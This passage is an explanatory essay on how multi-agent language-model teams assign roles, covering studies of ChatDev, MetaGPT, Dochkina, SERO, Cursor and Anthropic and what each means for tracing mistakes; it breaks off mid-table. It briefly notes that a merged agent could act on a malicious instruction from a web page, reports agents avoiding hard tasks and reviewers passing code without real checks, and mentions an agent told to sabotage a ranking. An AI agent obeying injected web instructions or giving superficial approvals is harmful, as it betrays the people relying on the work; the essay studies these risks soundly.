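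An agent can keep to its role and still do the job badly. In one case, ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves. They had checked things like whether the code compiled, but not whether it followed the rules of chess. An auditor who only counted completed reviews would have found nothing wrong. On a set of simple programming tasks, ChatDev produced a correct program only a third of the time, and MetaGPT 40 per cent of the time.

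Cemri and colleagues then changed ChatDev while keeping the same underlying model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check of whether the program met its overall purpose raised it by 15.6 points. The second result suggests that ChatDev's reviewers missed some errors because their instructions didn't tell them to check for those errors, not because the shared model couldn't detect them. Different models might still help, but better instructions for the checker are easier to try.

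Dividing work among roles causes some failures. In one log, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read that the username should be a phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed, and the supervisor did not ask why. They kept trying until the task failed. A single agent doing both jobs would have had the information it needed.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined problems that developers had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and found that 63 per cent were of types missing from the Cemri taxonomy. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer agents that can consult a stronger model and found that checking failures were still common on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems.

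### The 2026 advice to merge roles

As models have improved, the case for dividing work among specialists has weakened. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reran several earlier comparisons with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that the advantage of multi-agent systems shrank. Across seven datasets, the multi-agent systems also processed 4 to 220 times as much input text as single agents.

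Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to fold some subagents, which are helpers called by a main agent, back into that main agent. It recommends one agent with "skills", sets of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for them. In Anthropic's comparisons across several business customers, this design frequently produced better quality than a team of subagents, and often cost less and responded faster. One company had a dozen specialists in its customer service agent and struggled to keep their tone consistent. Anthropic has observed many such systems closely, but they belong to its own customers, and the deployments it described had benefited from the change.

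OpenHands, an open-source project for coding agents, takes a similar position. Its *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* accepts that specialised agents work well when they have suitable tools and instructions, but argues that one capable model can have all of those tools and instructions. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* tested this with an agent that could run code, search and browse the web, and read files. The agent beat specialised agents by 9.1 percentage points on each of two benchmarks, one of software problems and one of office work, and by 1.3 points on a third that tests general assistants. The evidence from both organisations is about results, and neither compared how easily people could trace or correct mistakes.

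Anthropic's advice concerns only subagents that plan, direct requests or cover a particular subject. Anthropic still recommends separate agents for checking, parallel work and limiting permissions. Following this advice in MetaGPT would probably mean merging the product manager, architect and project manager into the engineer, and keeping the tester separate.

The merged agent could still write a requirements document for a user to read. But in MetaGPT the architect needs that document, so a serious omission is likely to affect the design. The merged agent can continue from memory even if the document is incomplete or out of date. The investigator looking for the undo button could then find a tidy set of documents that no longer describes how the agent built the program. To keep the document useful, the company could make the agent wait for a person's approval before writing code, and have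 a separate agent test the program against the approved version.

Merging roles also combines their permissions. MetaGPT's product manager can search the web and its engineer can run code. A merged agent could do both, so a malicious instruction on a web page could reach an agent able to act on it immediately. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users keep permissions separate by setting them for each subagent.

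On the other hand, it is clear which agent made a mistake, and agents have fewer opportunities to interfere with one another. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an engineer's account of a session with four subagents, describes one running a command that temporarily sets aside unfinished changes while others were editing files in the same folder. Nothing broke, but if an edit had been lost, the agent that wrote it could have appeared to be at fault.

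A company that keeps a separate reviewer needs more than the name to make it independent. UT Austin's lecture slides *Sequential subagents* stress that a fresh start helps only if the designer also limits the evidence the new agent sees and the job it has to do. They recommend passing on lasting documents instead of conversation summaries. Even a useful specialist can leave a gap in the record. The programmer Simon Willison describes test-running subagents that report only the failures, to spare the main agent pages of output, so anyone who later wants to know which tests passed will also need the subagent's log.

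Long projects may still need several agents, but inspection points do not have to be organized by role. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026), a guest article on OpenHands' blog, describes agents that work on separate copies of the code and combine their changes through Git, the standard system for recording versions of software. A reviewer can examine each change before it joins the main version, whichever role produced it. Each agent still needs its own identity in Git rather than the user's name.

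## A 25,000-task experiment in which agents choose their own roles

One alternative to a rigid pipeline like MetaGPT's is to merge several roles into one agent. Another is to keep the team and let its members choose their own roles. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested this with eight language models and teams of 4 to 256 agents, and concluded that assigning roles in advance imposes a human limitation on agents that don't share it. The experiment measured the quality, cost and speed of the teams' work, but not whether anyone could trace or correct a mistake. Its largest reported gains in quality came from comparisons with something other than fixed roles.

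Dochkina counts more than 25,000 runs in all, although the three series of tests listed in the paper add up to 20,810.

### Four ways to divide a task

The main comparison is between four protocols, or sets of rules for dividing up a task.

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it does its part | Model calls for *N* agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | The task and the role it has received | *N* + 1 |
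| Sequential | Each agent, when its turn comes | The finished work of every agent before it | *N* |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after a round of announcements | What the other agents intend to do | 2*N* |
| Shared | Each agent, at the same moment as the rest | Which roles agents took in earlier tasks | *N* |

For example, a company might want a plan for moving to a stricter security system. Under Coordinator, one agent reads the task and might appoint a network engineer, a legal adviser and a budget analyst, who write their parts at the same time. Under Sequential, the agents take turns in a fixed order. The third agent reads what the first two have written, and if it notices that nobody has dealt with the budget, it can make itself the budget analyst. It can also skip the task if it decides it has nothing to add.

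Under Broadcast, all the agents announce what they intend to do and can then change their plans once. Under Shared, they know only who did what in the past, so three may write about the budget and none about the law. Dochkina blames this kind of duplication for Shared's poor results.

The tasks came in four levels of difficulty. Level 1 tasks stay within one field, such as checking the security of a programming interface, and level 2 tasks combine two. Level 3 tasks cover at least three fields and take 10 to 20 steps, with later phases depending on earlier ones, as in the security plan above. Level 4 tasks have no single correct answer. They also leave out information and involve people with conflicting goals, such as a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief competing for resources.

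### What the teams scored

A language model acting as judge gave each answer one to four points for accuracy, completeness, coherence and actionability, meaning how ready the answer was for practical use. The quality score is

*Q* = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + actionability) / 16

so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

| Test | Sequential | Coordinator | Broadcast | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
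| Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini, levels 3 and 4 | 0.724 | 0.640 | 0.510 | 0.503 |
| 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, level 3 | 0.875 | 0.767 | – | – |
| 16 agents, DeepSeek v3.2, level 3 | 0.829 | 0.738 | – | – |
| 16 agents, GLM-5, level 3 | 0.800 | 0.713 | – | – |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 14 per cent higher than Coordinator, earning 14.0 of the judge's 16 points against 12.3. In the pilot it scored 44 per cent higher than Shared, with 11.6 points against 8.0. The points are easier to interpret than the percentages because the scoring scale starts at 0.25 rather than zero. The differences are too consistent to be chance. In the larger test, Sequential beat Coordinator with all three models, each time with a *p*-value below 0.001.

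It is less certain that people would prefer the same answers. Dochkina acknowledges that AI judges may favour wordy writing, and proposes having people rate 50 to 100 of the tasks. This bias could matter a good deal here because an agent that has read the earlier contributions can add to them and make them fit together better, which might raise scores for completeness and coherence without making the advice any sounder. The tasks were also artificial, so nobody carried out a security plan to see whether it worked.

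Increasing team size from 64 to 256 agents raised the score only from 0.964 to 0.967, which is not a statistically significant difference. But these were level 1 tasks, on which the smaller teams already scored close to full marks, and about 45 per cent of the agents in the largest teams were idle.

### What the 14 per cent compares

In the Coordinator protocol, the coordinating agent chooses new roles for every task, so an agent that was a legal adviser in one task may be a tester in the next. Both protocols therefore have fluid roles but differ in who assigns them. The comparison does not include a team with fixed roles, such as MetaGPT's, which keeps the same five jobs from start to finish.

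Sequential's 44 per cent gain over Shared has even less to do with freedom. Agents choose their own roles under all three protocols, yet Sequential scored 0.724, Broadcast 0.510 and Shared 0.503. The protocols differ mainly in what the agents can read. In the pilot, agents that chose freely without seeing the others' finished work did worse than agents that took orders from a coordinator.

Dochkina's explanation is also about information. Finished work shows exactly what remains to be done, whereas an intention may change, a record of past roles may not suit the present task, and a coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement. If this plausible explanation is right, the gain over Coordinator could come from better information, from self-chosen roles, or from both. Dochkina reports no test that separates the two, such as having a coordinator assign the roles and then letting the agents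 work in turn, each reading the earlier work. The 14 per cent gain is therefore evidence for the whole Sequential arrangement, and a designer who copied only the free choice of roles might get none of it.

Under Sequential, agents cannot work in parallel, and each has to read everything written before its turn. If all 16 agents in a team contribute, they read one another's contributions 120 times in total. This reading adds overhead, although Dochkina also writes that an agent can switch from architect to analyst with none. DeepSeek used about 47,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per level 3 task under Sequential, and Dochkina's efficiency figure implies that it used roughly 28,000 under Coordinator.

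### Free and fixed roles compared directly

One smaller test did compare free roles with fixed ones, in teams of eight. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents that chose their own roles scored 0.594 and agents with fixed roles scored 0.574, a gain of 3.5 per cent. With GLM-5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, free roles scored 0.519 and fixed roles again scored 0.574, a loss of 9.6 per cent. Out of the judge's 16 points, free roles raised Claude's score by about a third of a point and lowered GLM-5's by almost one point.

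Dochkina concludes that agents above a capability threshold do better when they organise themselves, while those below it need structure. To be above it, a model must be able to judge its own competence, reason through many steps and follow the protocol precisely. Dochkina's evidence for the first ability is that Claude's agents sat out 8.6 per cent of the time and GLM-5's only 0.8 per cent.

A threshold is a reasonable guess, but two models are too few to locate one, and Dochkina gives no significance test for either difference. Some of the other results also don't fit a threshold well. GLM-5 did 12 per cent better under Sequential than under Coordinator, in a test where Dochkina counts it among the strong models. If choosing roles harms GLM-5, most of that gain probably came from reading the earlier work. This is only an inference, because the teams differed in size and followed different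 rules. Dochkina also says that models below the threshold abstain too often, which is hard to reconcile with an abstention rate of 0.8 per cent.

Claude's scores in two other tests, cited as evidence that strong models benefit most from freedom, reveal little about the effect of roles because the tests used different tasks and team sizes. Claude scored 0.689 in teams of 32 with a fixed structure and 0.875 in teams of 16 under Sequential. DeepSeek's score fell from 0.978 to 0.829 between the same two tests, which by the same reasoning would mean that freedom harmed DeepSeek.

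The direct test is the relevant evidence for a designer choosing between free and fixed roles, and its results are small and mixed. Trying both with the designer's own model and tasks would be safer than relying on a general rule.

### What 5,006 role names amount to

When agents chose their own roles, teams of eight produced 5,006 different role names, and teams of 64 produced 5,010. In the larger teams, 54 per cent of the names appeared only once. Dochkina takes this as a sign that agents reinvent their specialities for each task instead of settling into positions.

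The role names alone cannot show whether the agents did different work. An agent that calls itself a "security analyst" in one task and a "security review lead" in the next adds two names to the count, even if it does the same work in both. To tell whether the roles differed, someone would have to examine the work done under each name.

El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, examined behaviour by having agents discuss a project, such as building a food delivery app, with no assigned roles. Two AI judges marked each message for behaviours such as taking the lead, agreeing with others or giving technical detail, and a person checked a sample. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, average similarity was 0.56 among agents running on different models and 0.85 among agents all running on the same model. Agents can therefore behave differently without assigned roles,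 but they differ far less when they share a model. The Sequential teams in Dochkina's main comparison each ran on a single model, so agents with different titles may still have behaved similarly. El Kandoussi did not examine whether varied teams did better work, and the behaviours he counted are social habits more than professional skills.

Role instructions can change what an agent does. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran teams of three agents on competition mathematics problems. In the standard setup, a planner broke each problem down, an executor solved it and a reviewer checked the answer. The researchers then replaced the roles with the same general prompt for all three agents. With roles, all three agents offered their own final answer in at most 12 per cent of first rounds. Without roles, they did so in at least 84 per cent. The planner changed most,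 because it was not allowed to give an answer in its original role. Yet the teams' first submitted answers were no less accurate without roles.

The reviewer also decided when to submit the team's answer to an outside evaluator, which had the solution and returned a hint if the answer was wrong. Reviewers often held answers back, so their teams got fewer hints. With Google's Gemma 4 model, teams with roles eventually corrected 22 per cent of the problems they had first got wrong, compared with 61 per cent for teams without roles. On a subset of 400 problems, Yang and colleagues then kept every role instruction but submitted the answer in each round regardless of the reviewer's decision. The correction rate rose from 20 to 61 per cent.

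So most of the apparent harm from roles came from one permission, and renaming the reviewer would not have removed it. A cautious reviewer hurt performance in this experiment because wrong submissions carried no penalty and the evaluator was always right. If a submission released a payment or deleted a customer's files, that caution might be the main reason to have a reviewer.

Other tests suggest that a title without instructions adds little. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, had agents build data-analysis programs and found that a professional title gave no gain over having no role, while instructions on how to do the work helped. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) drew groups of ten from a set of 20 personas and found no evidence that a group's mix of personas affected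 its performance. All of these results concern behaviour or accuracy, but they also bear on accountability, because readers may learn very little from a log full of job titles about which agent did what.

### What an investigator could learn from such a team

Sequential has one advantage for tracing mistakes, though Dochkina did not test it. Because the agents work in a fixed order, each can have a stable identity, such as "agent 7", even if it changes its role. The log can also record exactly what each agent had read before it acted. If agent 3 made a mistake and agent 7 repeated it, an investigator can see that agent 7 had already read the mistake.

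The role names are much less useful because most names in the larger teams occur only once. A company that wants to know how often its security reviewers miss a certain flaw, for example, needs to be able to group those reviewers into one category.

Sequential also makes it harder to say who should have acted. Suppose the security plan goes out without legal advice. Under Coordinator, the investigator can see from the assignments that the coordinating agent never appointed a lawyer. Under Sequential, every agent either chose another role or sat out, and none broke a rule. This is a very clear case of the problem of many hands, because the agents have only the duties they chose. A designer could fix it with little effort by listing the jobs that must be done and accepting the result only once an agent has claimed each one.

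None of Dochkina's measures would detect this problem. The closest is a risk score for errors and rule violations, which counts towards an overall performance index. Dochkina also proposes three rings of governance. People alone would set the mission and values. The system could suggest changes to standards, including audits, but people would have to approve them. The agents would control the details of coordination. Dochkina puts people in charge of the rules but doesn't specify which person must explain a bad result, and describes the proposal as a theoretical model that has not yet been tested in practice.

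### Competing for a role before a debate

In Dochkina's main comparison, which agent took which role made little difference because all the agents ran on the same model. The choice matters more when agents run on different models. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5, Amazon's Nova Premier and Mistral's Pixtral compete for roles in a debate.

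The roles stay the same. In one version of the debate, one agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a third judges. Before each question, every model writes a trial contribution for every role. All three models then score all the contributions, including their own, and the model with the highest average for a role gets it. It keeps the role until the debate on that question ends, and one model can win several roles.

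The scoring criteria cover how well a model performs the role as well as what it knows. In one trial, a model competing for the role of arguing against an answer agreed with it instead. The reviewing model gave it 2 out of 5 and gave 5 to a rival that had found the error. A trial like this tests whether a model can do the job, which letting it choose its own title does not.

| Who fills the roles | Argument for and against | Debate between reasoning methods |
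|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 in every role | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Random assignment, worst of three | 50.7% | 53.6% |
| Random assignment, best of three | 55.6% | 60.3% |
| Winners of the competition | 59.2% | 66.3% |

These are the shares of correct answers on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Claude scored highest of the three models when one model filled every role. The competition scored about 5 percentage points higher than that in one kind of debate and about 7 in the other. The questions have known answers, so the improvement does not depend on a judge's taste, as scoring did in Dochkina's experiment.

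Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, however. With three models and three roles, the system produces nine trial contributions and 27 sets of scores before the debate begins. Zhang, Kim and colleagues acknowledge the added computation, but they do not compare their method with a debate that uses the same amount on more attempts.

This arrangement is a compromise between fixed and fluid roles, and it would be fairly easy to audit. An investigator could look up which agent held each role on a given question and see from the scores why. The experiment measured only accuracy, so nobody has checked how useful those records would be.

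### Teams in which nobody has a role

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents reach an answer through discussion alone. They put four agents together with no roles or leader. Each agent first gave its own opinion, and then the team held four rounds of discussion. The majority view at the end became the team's answer.

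One set of tests came from research on human groups. In one of these tests, the team had to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a fire on a yacht. The researchers gave one agent the reasoning behind an expert ranking and measured how far the team's ranking was from the expert ranking. The team's error was 56 per cent larger than that of the informed agent working alone, and 59 per cent larger when the researchers told the team which agent was the expert. The difference is within the margin of error, so telling the team did not help.

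The transcripts show why teams lost some of their expert's advantage. In a similar exercise about a crash on the Moon, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side in suits that control temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more tended to do worse in two of the three exercises, and teams that deferred to the expert tended to do better. Larger teams lost more of the expert's advantage.

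When the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the team's result suffered only slightly, probably because this tendency led the others to dilute bad advice as well as good. These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small and now old, so newer models may be better at judging when to defer.

The other set of tests used stronger models and ordinary benchmarks, with 100 questions from each.

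| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert is | Best single model | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams scored 6.3 to 41.1 per cent below their best member. The "best member" is whichever agent was right on each question, so the comparison is with the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the loss is (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41.1 per cent. No real team could reach that standard without knowing the answers, and on multiple-choice questions some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

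A company would more likely ask whether to use the team or its best model alone. The team scored half a point to two points below the best model on four of the five benchmarks, and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. That is a poor result for running four agents. Teams with a known expert beat the best single model on four benchmarks, but the researchers had picked the expert for each question by checking which model performed best on it.

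The paper recommends explicit roles and workflows for current multi-agent teams. That may be good advice, but the experiments did not include a team with fixed roles, so they show that open discussion has a weakness but not that fixed roles would correct it. Giving one agent the final say might help more than giving all four a title. It would also help an investigator, because when four agents negotiate a ranking of eighth for the heating unit, the result is a joint product that can't be attributed to any one of them, much like ChatDev's negotiated solutions.

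### Accepting only changes that keep certain functions

*Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) describes SERO, a system that can change its own roles but cannot lose essential ones. SERO keeps a pool of roles and picks a small team from it for each task. Each role has a card that lists its instructions, skills, communication style and type. The card also marks the role as protected if it is essential.

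During training, a controller program can propose adding a role, removing one or leaving the pool alone. Each change must respect five "contracts":

- Some role still covers each required skill.
- The roles can still pass their work to one another.
- A role that checks for errors remains available.
- One protected role still produces the final answer.
- The answer still has the required format.

If a change passes these checks, SERO does the same task with the old pool and the new one, and keeps the change only if the score improves enough. Otherwise it restores the old pool exactly.

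SERO also keeps a running estimate of each role's value, based partly on what happens without it:

contribution of a role = score with the role − score without it

It uses these estimates to decide which roles to put on a team, what order they should work in, and which ones it might remove.

Ge and Guo tested SERO on planning, mathematics and physics, and questions about tables. With GPT-4o-mini it averaged 45.6 per cent, against 44.1 for the best alternative, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it averaged 66.5 against 61.0. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, a hand-designed team with fixed roles did slightly better than SERO, at 40.5 against 39.8. With all three models, changing roles at random was worse than leaving them unchanged.

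SERO's success depended much more on choosing the right roles for each task than on inventing new ones. Scores fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 points when Ge and Guo froze the pool of roles but kept everything else, compared with 1.4 to 13.2 points when they removed the estimates of each role's value.

All of this concerns accuracy, but the contracts would also make a changing team easier to hold to account. However much the pool changes, it always includes a checker, and people can identify the role that wrote the final answer. But although the checker can send a draft back for another attempt, it cannot block the answer. The contracts also don't cover permissions, so they would not stop a change that gave one role access to both the payment system and the approval button. And every change has to improve the score, so a role that made the work easier to trace without making it more accurate would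 be rejected.

### How unrecorded role changes can look like better teamwork

Researchers who compare team structures need to know whether the roles also changed. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested methods that make teams more efficient by removing agents or the connections between them. Before each comparison, they gave every position in the team a fixed role.

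They did this because of a common programming shortcut. Many systems assign roles in order from a list as they create the agents. Suppose the list is mathematician, analyst, programmer, inspector. If a method removes the second agent, the system creates the remaining three from the same list, so the agent that was the programmer becomes the analyst and the inspector becomes the programmer. The team has lost its inspector instead of its analyst. If accuracy then rises, the researcher may credit the simpler structure when the cause was a different mix of instructions.

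Pinning prevents this accident and exposes deliberate changes. One of the five methods, GPTSwarm, rearranged the roles in 13 of the 38 settings tested without changing the number of agents or connections, so those counts alone would not have revealed the rearrangement.

The methods looked less impressive when the roles were held fixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with removing the same amount of structure at random, and the method did better in 12 of 25 comparisons, about what chance would produce. They used small models, and stronger ones might give different results.

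Removing a role can also remove information without anyone noticing. In the mathematics experiment by Yang and colleagues, the evaluator's hints reached agents through a slot in their role instructions, so deleting the instructions also deleted the hints. With Gemma 4, the team without roles then corrected only 5 per cent of its mistakes, against 22 per cent for the team with roles. When the team without roles got the hints by another route, it corrected 61 per cent, which suggests that its low score came from losing the hints rather than the roles.

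Dochkina's comparison of Sequential and Coordinator has a similar weakness, because what the agents read changed along with how they got their roles. The paper describes both changes, so readers can account for this. A shifted list of roles is harder to notice, and it can mislead an accident investigator as easily as a researcher. In the example above, the original team plan would still list the fourth agent as the inspector after the system had made it the programmer.

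## Large agent teams with free, prescribed and hierarchical roles

In Dochkina's experiment, each agent wrote part of an answer and then stopped. Dozens of agents working for hours on one piece of software have a harder job, because they change the same files, build on one another's unfinished work, and can spend hours duplicating another agent's work. In 2026, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and others ran such teams, some with free roles, some with prescribed roles and some with a leader. Most of their results concern output, but a few bear on how easy it was to tell afterwards which agent had done what.

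### Three ways to organise a team of 80

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents were asked to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and the team shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tested five Claude models with three prompts, and each run lasted 12 hours. The first prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. The second listed the types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it.

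The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and need for a lot of human direction. If so, the test could not show much about the value of roles, because even a well-organised team would have made a bad game. The prompts also changed only the agents' instructions. Anthropic does not mention giving the chief executive special permissions, so that agent may have had no way to enforce an assignment.

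Agents can do much better when software has a clear test of success. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler. A compiler turns source code into something a computer can run, and this one could build the Linux operating system. That result is easier to check than whether a game is fun.

In the game test, how the agents worked together depended much more on the model than on the prompt. Anthropic measured this in two ways. The first was the fraction of pull requests that the team had merged by the end of the run. A pull request is an agent's proposal to add its finished code to the shared version.

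The other measure, code sharing, shows how far agents worked on the same files. If *w* is the fraction of a file that an agent wrote, then 1 − *w* is the fraction that other agents wrote. An agent's score is the average of 1 − *w* over its files, with more weight on the files it wrote most of:

code sharing = Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*

An agent that wrote every line of every file it worked on scores 0. An agent that wrote all of one file and a fifth of another scores (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 1.2, or about 0.13. An agent that made only small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Anthropic reports each team's median score.

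The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst. In teams of 80 they opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, as the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because they shared little code. The median agent wrote nearly all of each file it worked on. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, merged most of its changes while sharing a fair amount of code.

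These figures measure coordination, and a team could score well on both while producing poor code. They also have some bearing on accountability. The Opus 4.8 agents settled into nearly fixed areas of work without being assigned any, and a fault in one of their files would usually lead back to a single author. A file from a Sonnet 5 team may have several authors, so an investigator would need its version history. Anthropic did not test how well faults could be traced in either case. Its graphs also average the three prompts, so they do not show whether teams with a chief executive shared more or less code than the others.

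### Searching for flaws with and without assigned areas

In another test, Anthropic compared assigned work with free choice more directly. One set of agents worked independently, each searching an assigned part of some open-source software for security flaws. The other set was a team of 45 agents that had identical prompts and a shared forum, and could search 15 software projects as they liked. The team's agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new.

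| Mythos Preview agents | Assigned areas | Free team |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 310,000 | About 100,000 |
| Where they looked | The core code of each project | Anywhere in the 15 projects |

Anthropic found the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when counting only flaws in the core code. The team with free choice found more than twelve times as many flaws in total, but it used about four times as many tokens and had more places to look. Roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code. The model also mattered a great deal, since a free team running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

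The free team benefited from agents that built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to prove the better approach in future. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the independent agents found nine that the team missed. The team concentrated on the places where it expected to find flaws most easily, while the independent agents had to search the places they were given.

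The same difference would matter if someone later exploited a flaw that both methods had missed. With assigned areas, a company could look up which agent was supposed to search that code and read what it did there. With a free team, as with Dochkina's self-chosen roles, no agent may have had that job, so the team would need to log the areas it searched as well as the flaws it found. The arbiter would be easier to examine because it kept one job throughout, and an investigator could review every finding it rejected.

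### Cursor's move from equal agents to planners and workers

When agents search for flaws, one agent's miss doesn't spoil another's search, but in most large software projects the agents depend on one another's work. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, at first let its agents organise themselves. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that planning ahead seemed too rigid because the right division of work was not obvious at the start. All the agents ranked equally. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock, which only one agent could hold at a time, was supposed to prevent two agents from claiming the same task.

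The locks worked badly. Agents kept them too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without one, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three. Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents began to avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for the hard problems.

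Cursor replaced the equal agents with planners, workers and a judge. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker takes a task, finishes it and adds the result to the shared code without having to think about the wider project. After each cycle, the judge decides whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems, and that hundreds of agents then worked for close to a week writing a web browser of over a million lines. Cursor also tried a permanent integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it delayed the work.

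Roles seem to have had a stronger effect here than in Anthropic's game test, possibly because a single chief executive there had to direct as many as 79 agents, while Cursor's planners could share the planning. However, Lin gives no measured comparison between the equal agents and their replacements, and Cursor has a commercial interest in showing that its system works.

Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, a later account, does include a measured comparison, but of two teams that both had planners and workers. Cursor gave its original system and a redesigned one the same task, models and time limit. They had to rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust, using only its 835-page manual. After four hours, the new system's databases answered between 73 and 85 per cent of a set of test queries correctly, against 11 to 77 per cent for the old system's.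 The contrast was greatest when all the agents ran on the model Grok 4.5:

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between changes | Over 70,000 in under two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

Dividing agents into planners and workers was therefore not enough. In the old system, planners unaware of each other built the same component in different ways, so the database ended up with three packages for SQL, its query language. In the worst case, 1,173 different agents worked on a single file. Each might add only a little code, and none was responsible for keeping the file small.

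Several of Cursor's changes affected who decides what. A planner must now make design decisions itself and ensure that no two branches of the work settle the same question. Agents record each decision in a shared document, and code that depends on a decision refers back to that document. When two changes conflict, an agent that wrote neither of them resolves the conflict. This brings back part of the integrator's job. Lin had reported in January that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but according to the later account, they are bad at it and tend to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own.

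Workers may also make a focused change outside their area if they judge it worthwhile, provided they leave a comment explaining why. Other agents whose code breaks as a result can find the comment and adapt. Cursor introduced all these rules to improve output, and Lin does not report anyone using them to investigate a mistake. They should still help with this, because an investigator could trace faulty code to the decision behind it and, if an agent had made a change outside its area, to the agent's stated reason.

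Cursor also uses several reviewers and gives them different material. One may read a worker's whole transcript, another only its output and another only the finished code. Some also run on different models. These differences make the reviewers less likely to all miss the same mistake, a risk when one model fills every role. Lin suspects that the reviews helped quality a lot, but did not test their effect separately.

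Fixed roles also save money, because a company can use an expensive model only where it is needed. With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, rebuilding SQLite cost $10,565. With Opus 4.8 planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work, it cost $1,339, and Lin judged the quality similar. A team in which any agent might have to plan could not save money this way.

### When a leader helps

The agents in Cursor's teams all worked towards one goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different person to serve and made the agents share a scarce resource. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent running their jobs overnight on a shared token budget that could not cover all the jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The sensible course was to finish the most important jobs and drop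 the rest, even though that would disappoint someone.

Paliskara and colleagues scored each team by the value of the jobs it finished, as a percentage of the best possible result.

| Who runs the jobs | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| An agent for each person, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| An agent for each person, unable to exchange messages | 7% | 2% |

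In the larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10 per cent did in teams of 16. Teams also used tokens on jobs that never finished.

The researchers then added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it gave advice while every agent kept its permissions. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the leader also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone.

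Some of the benefit may have come from the leader's instructions rather than its position. Every leader was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the single agent serving everyone was told only to do its best for everyone.

A second setting helps separate the two explanations. Four people each wanted a correction added to a piece of software before a deadline, and their agents shared the machines that test new code. In the hardest case, there was one machine with 105 minutes available, and testing all four corrections would take 130 minutes, so the agents had to leave one correction out.

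| Arrangement in the hardest case | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 65% | 55% |
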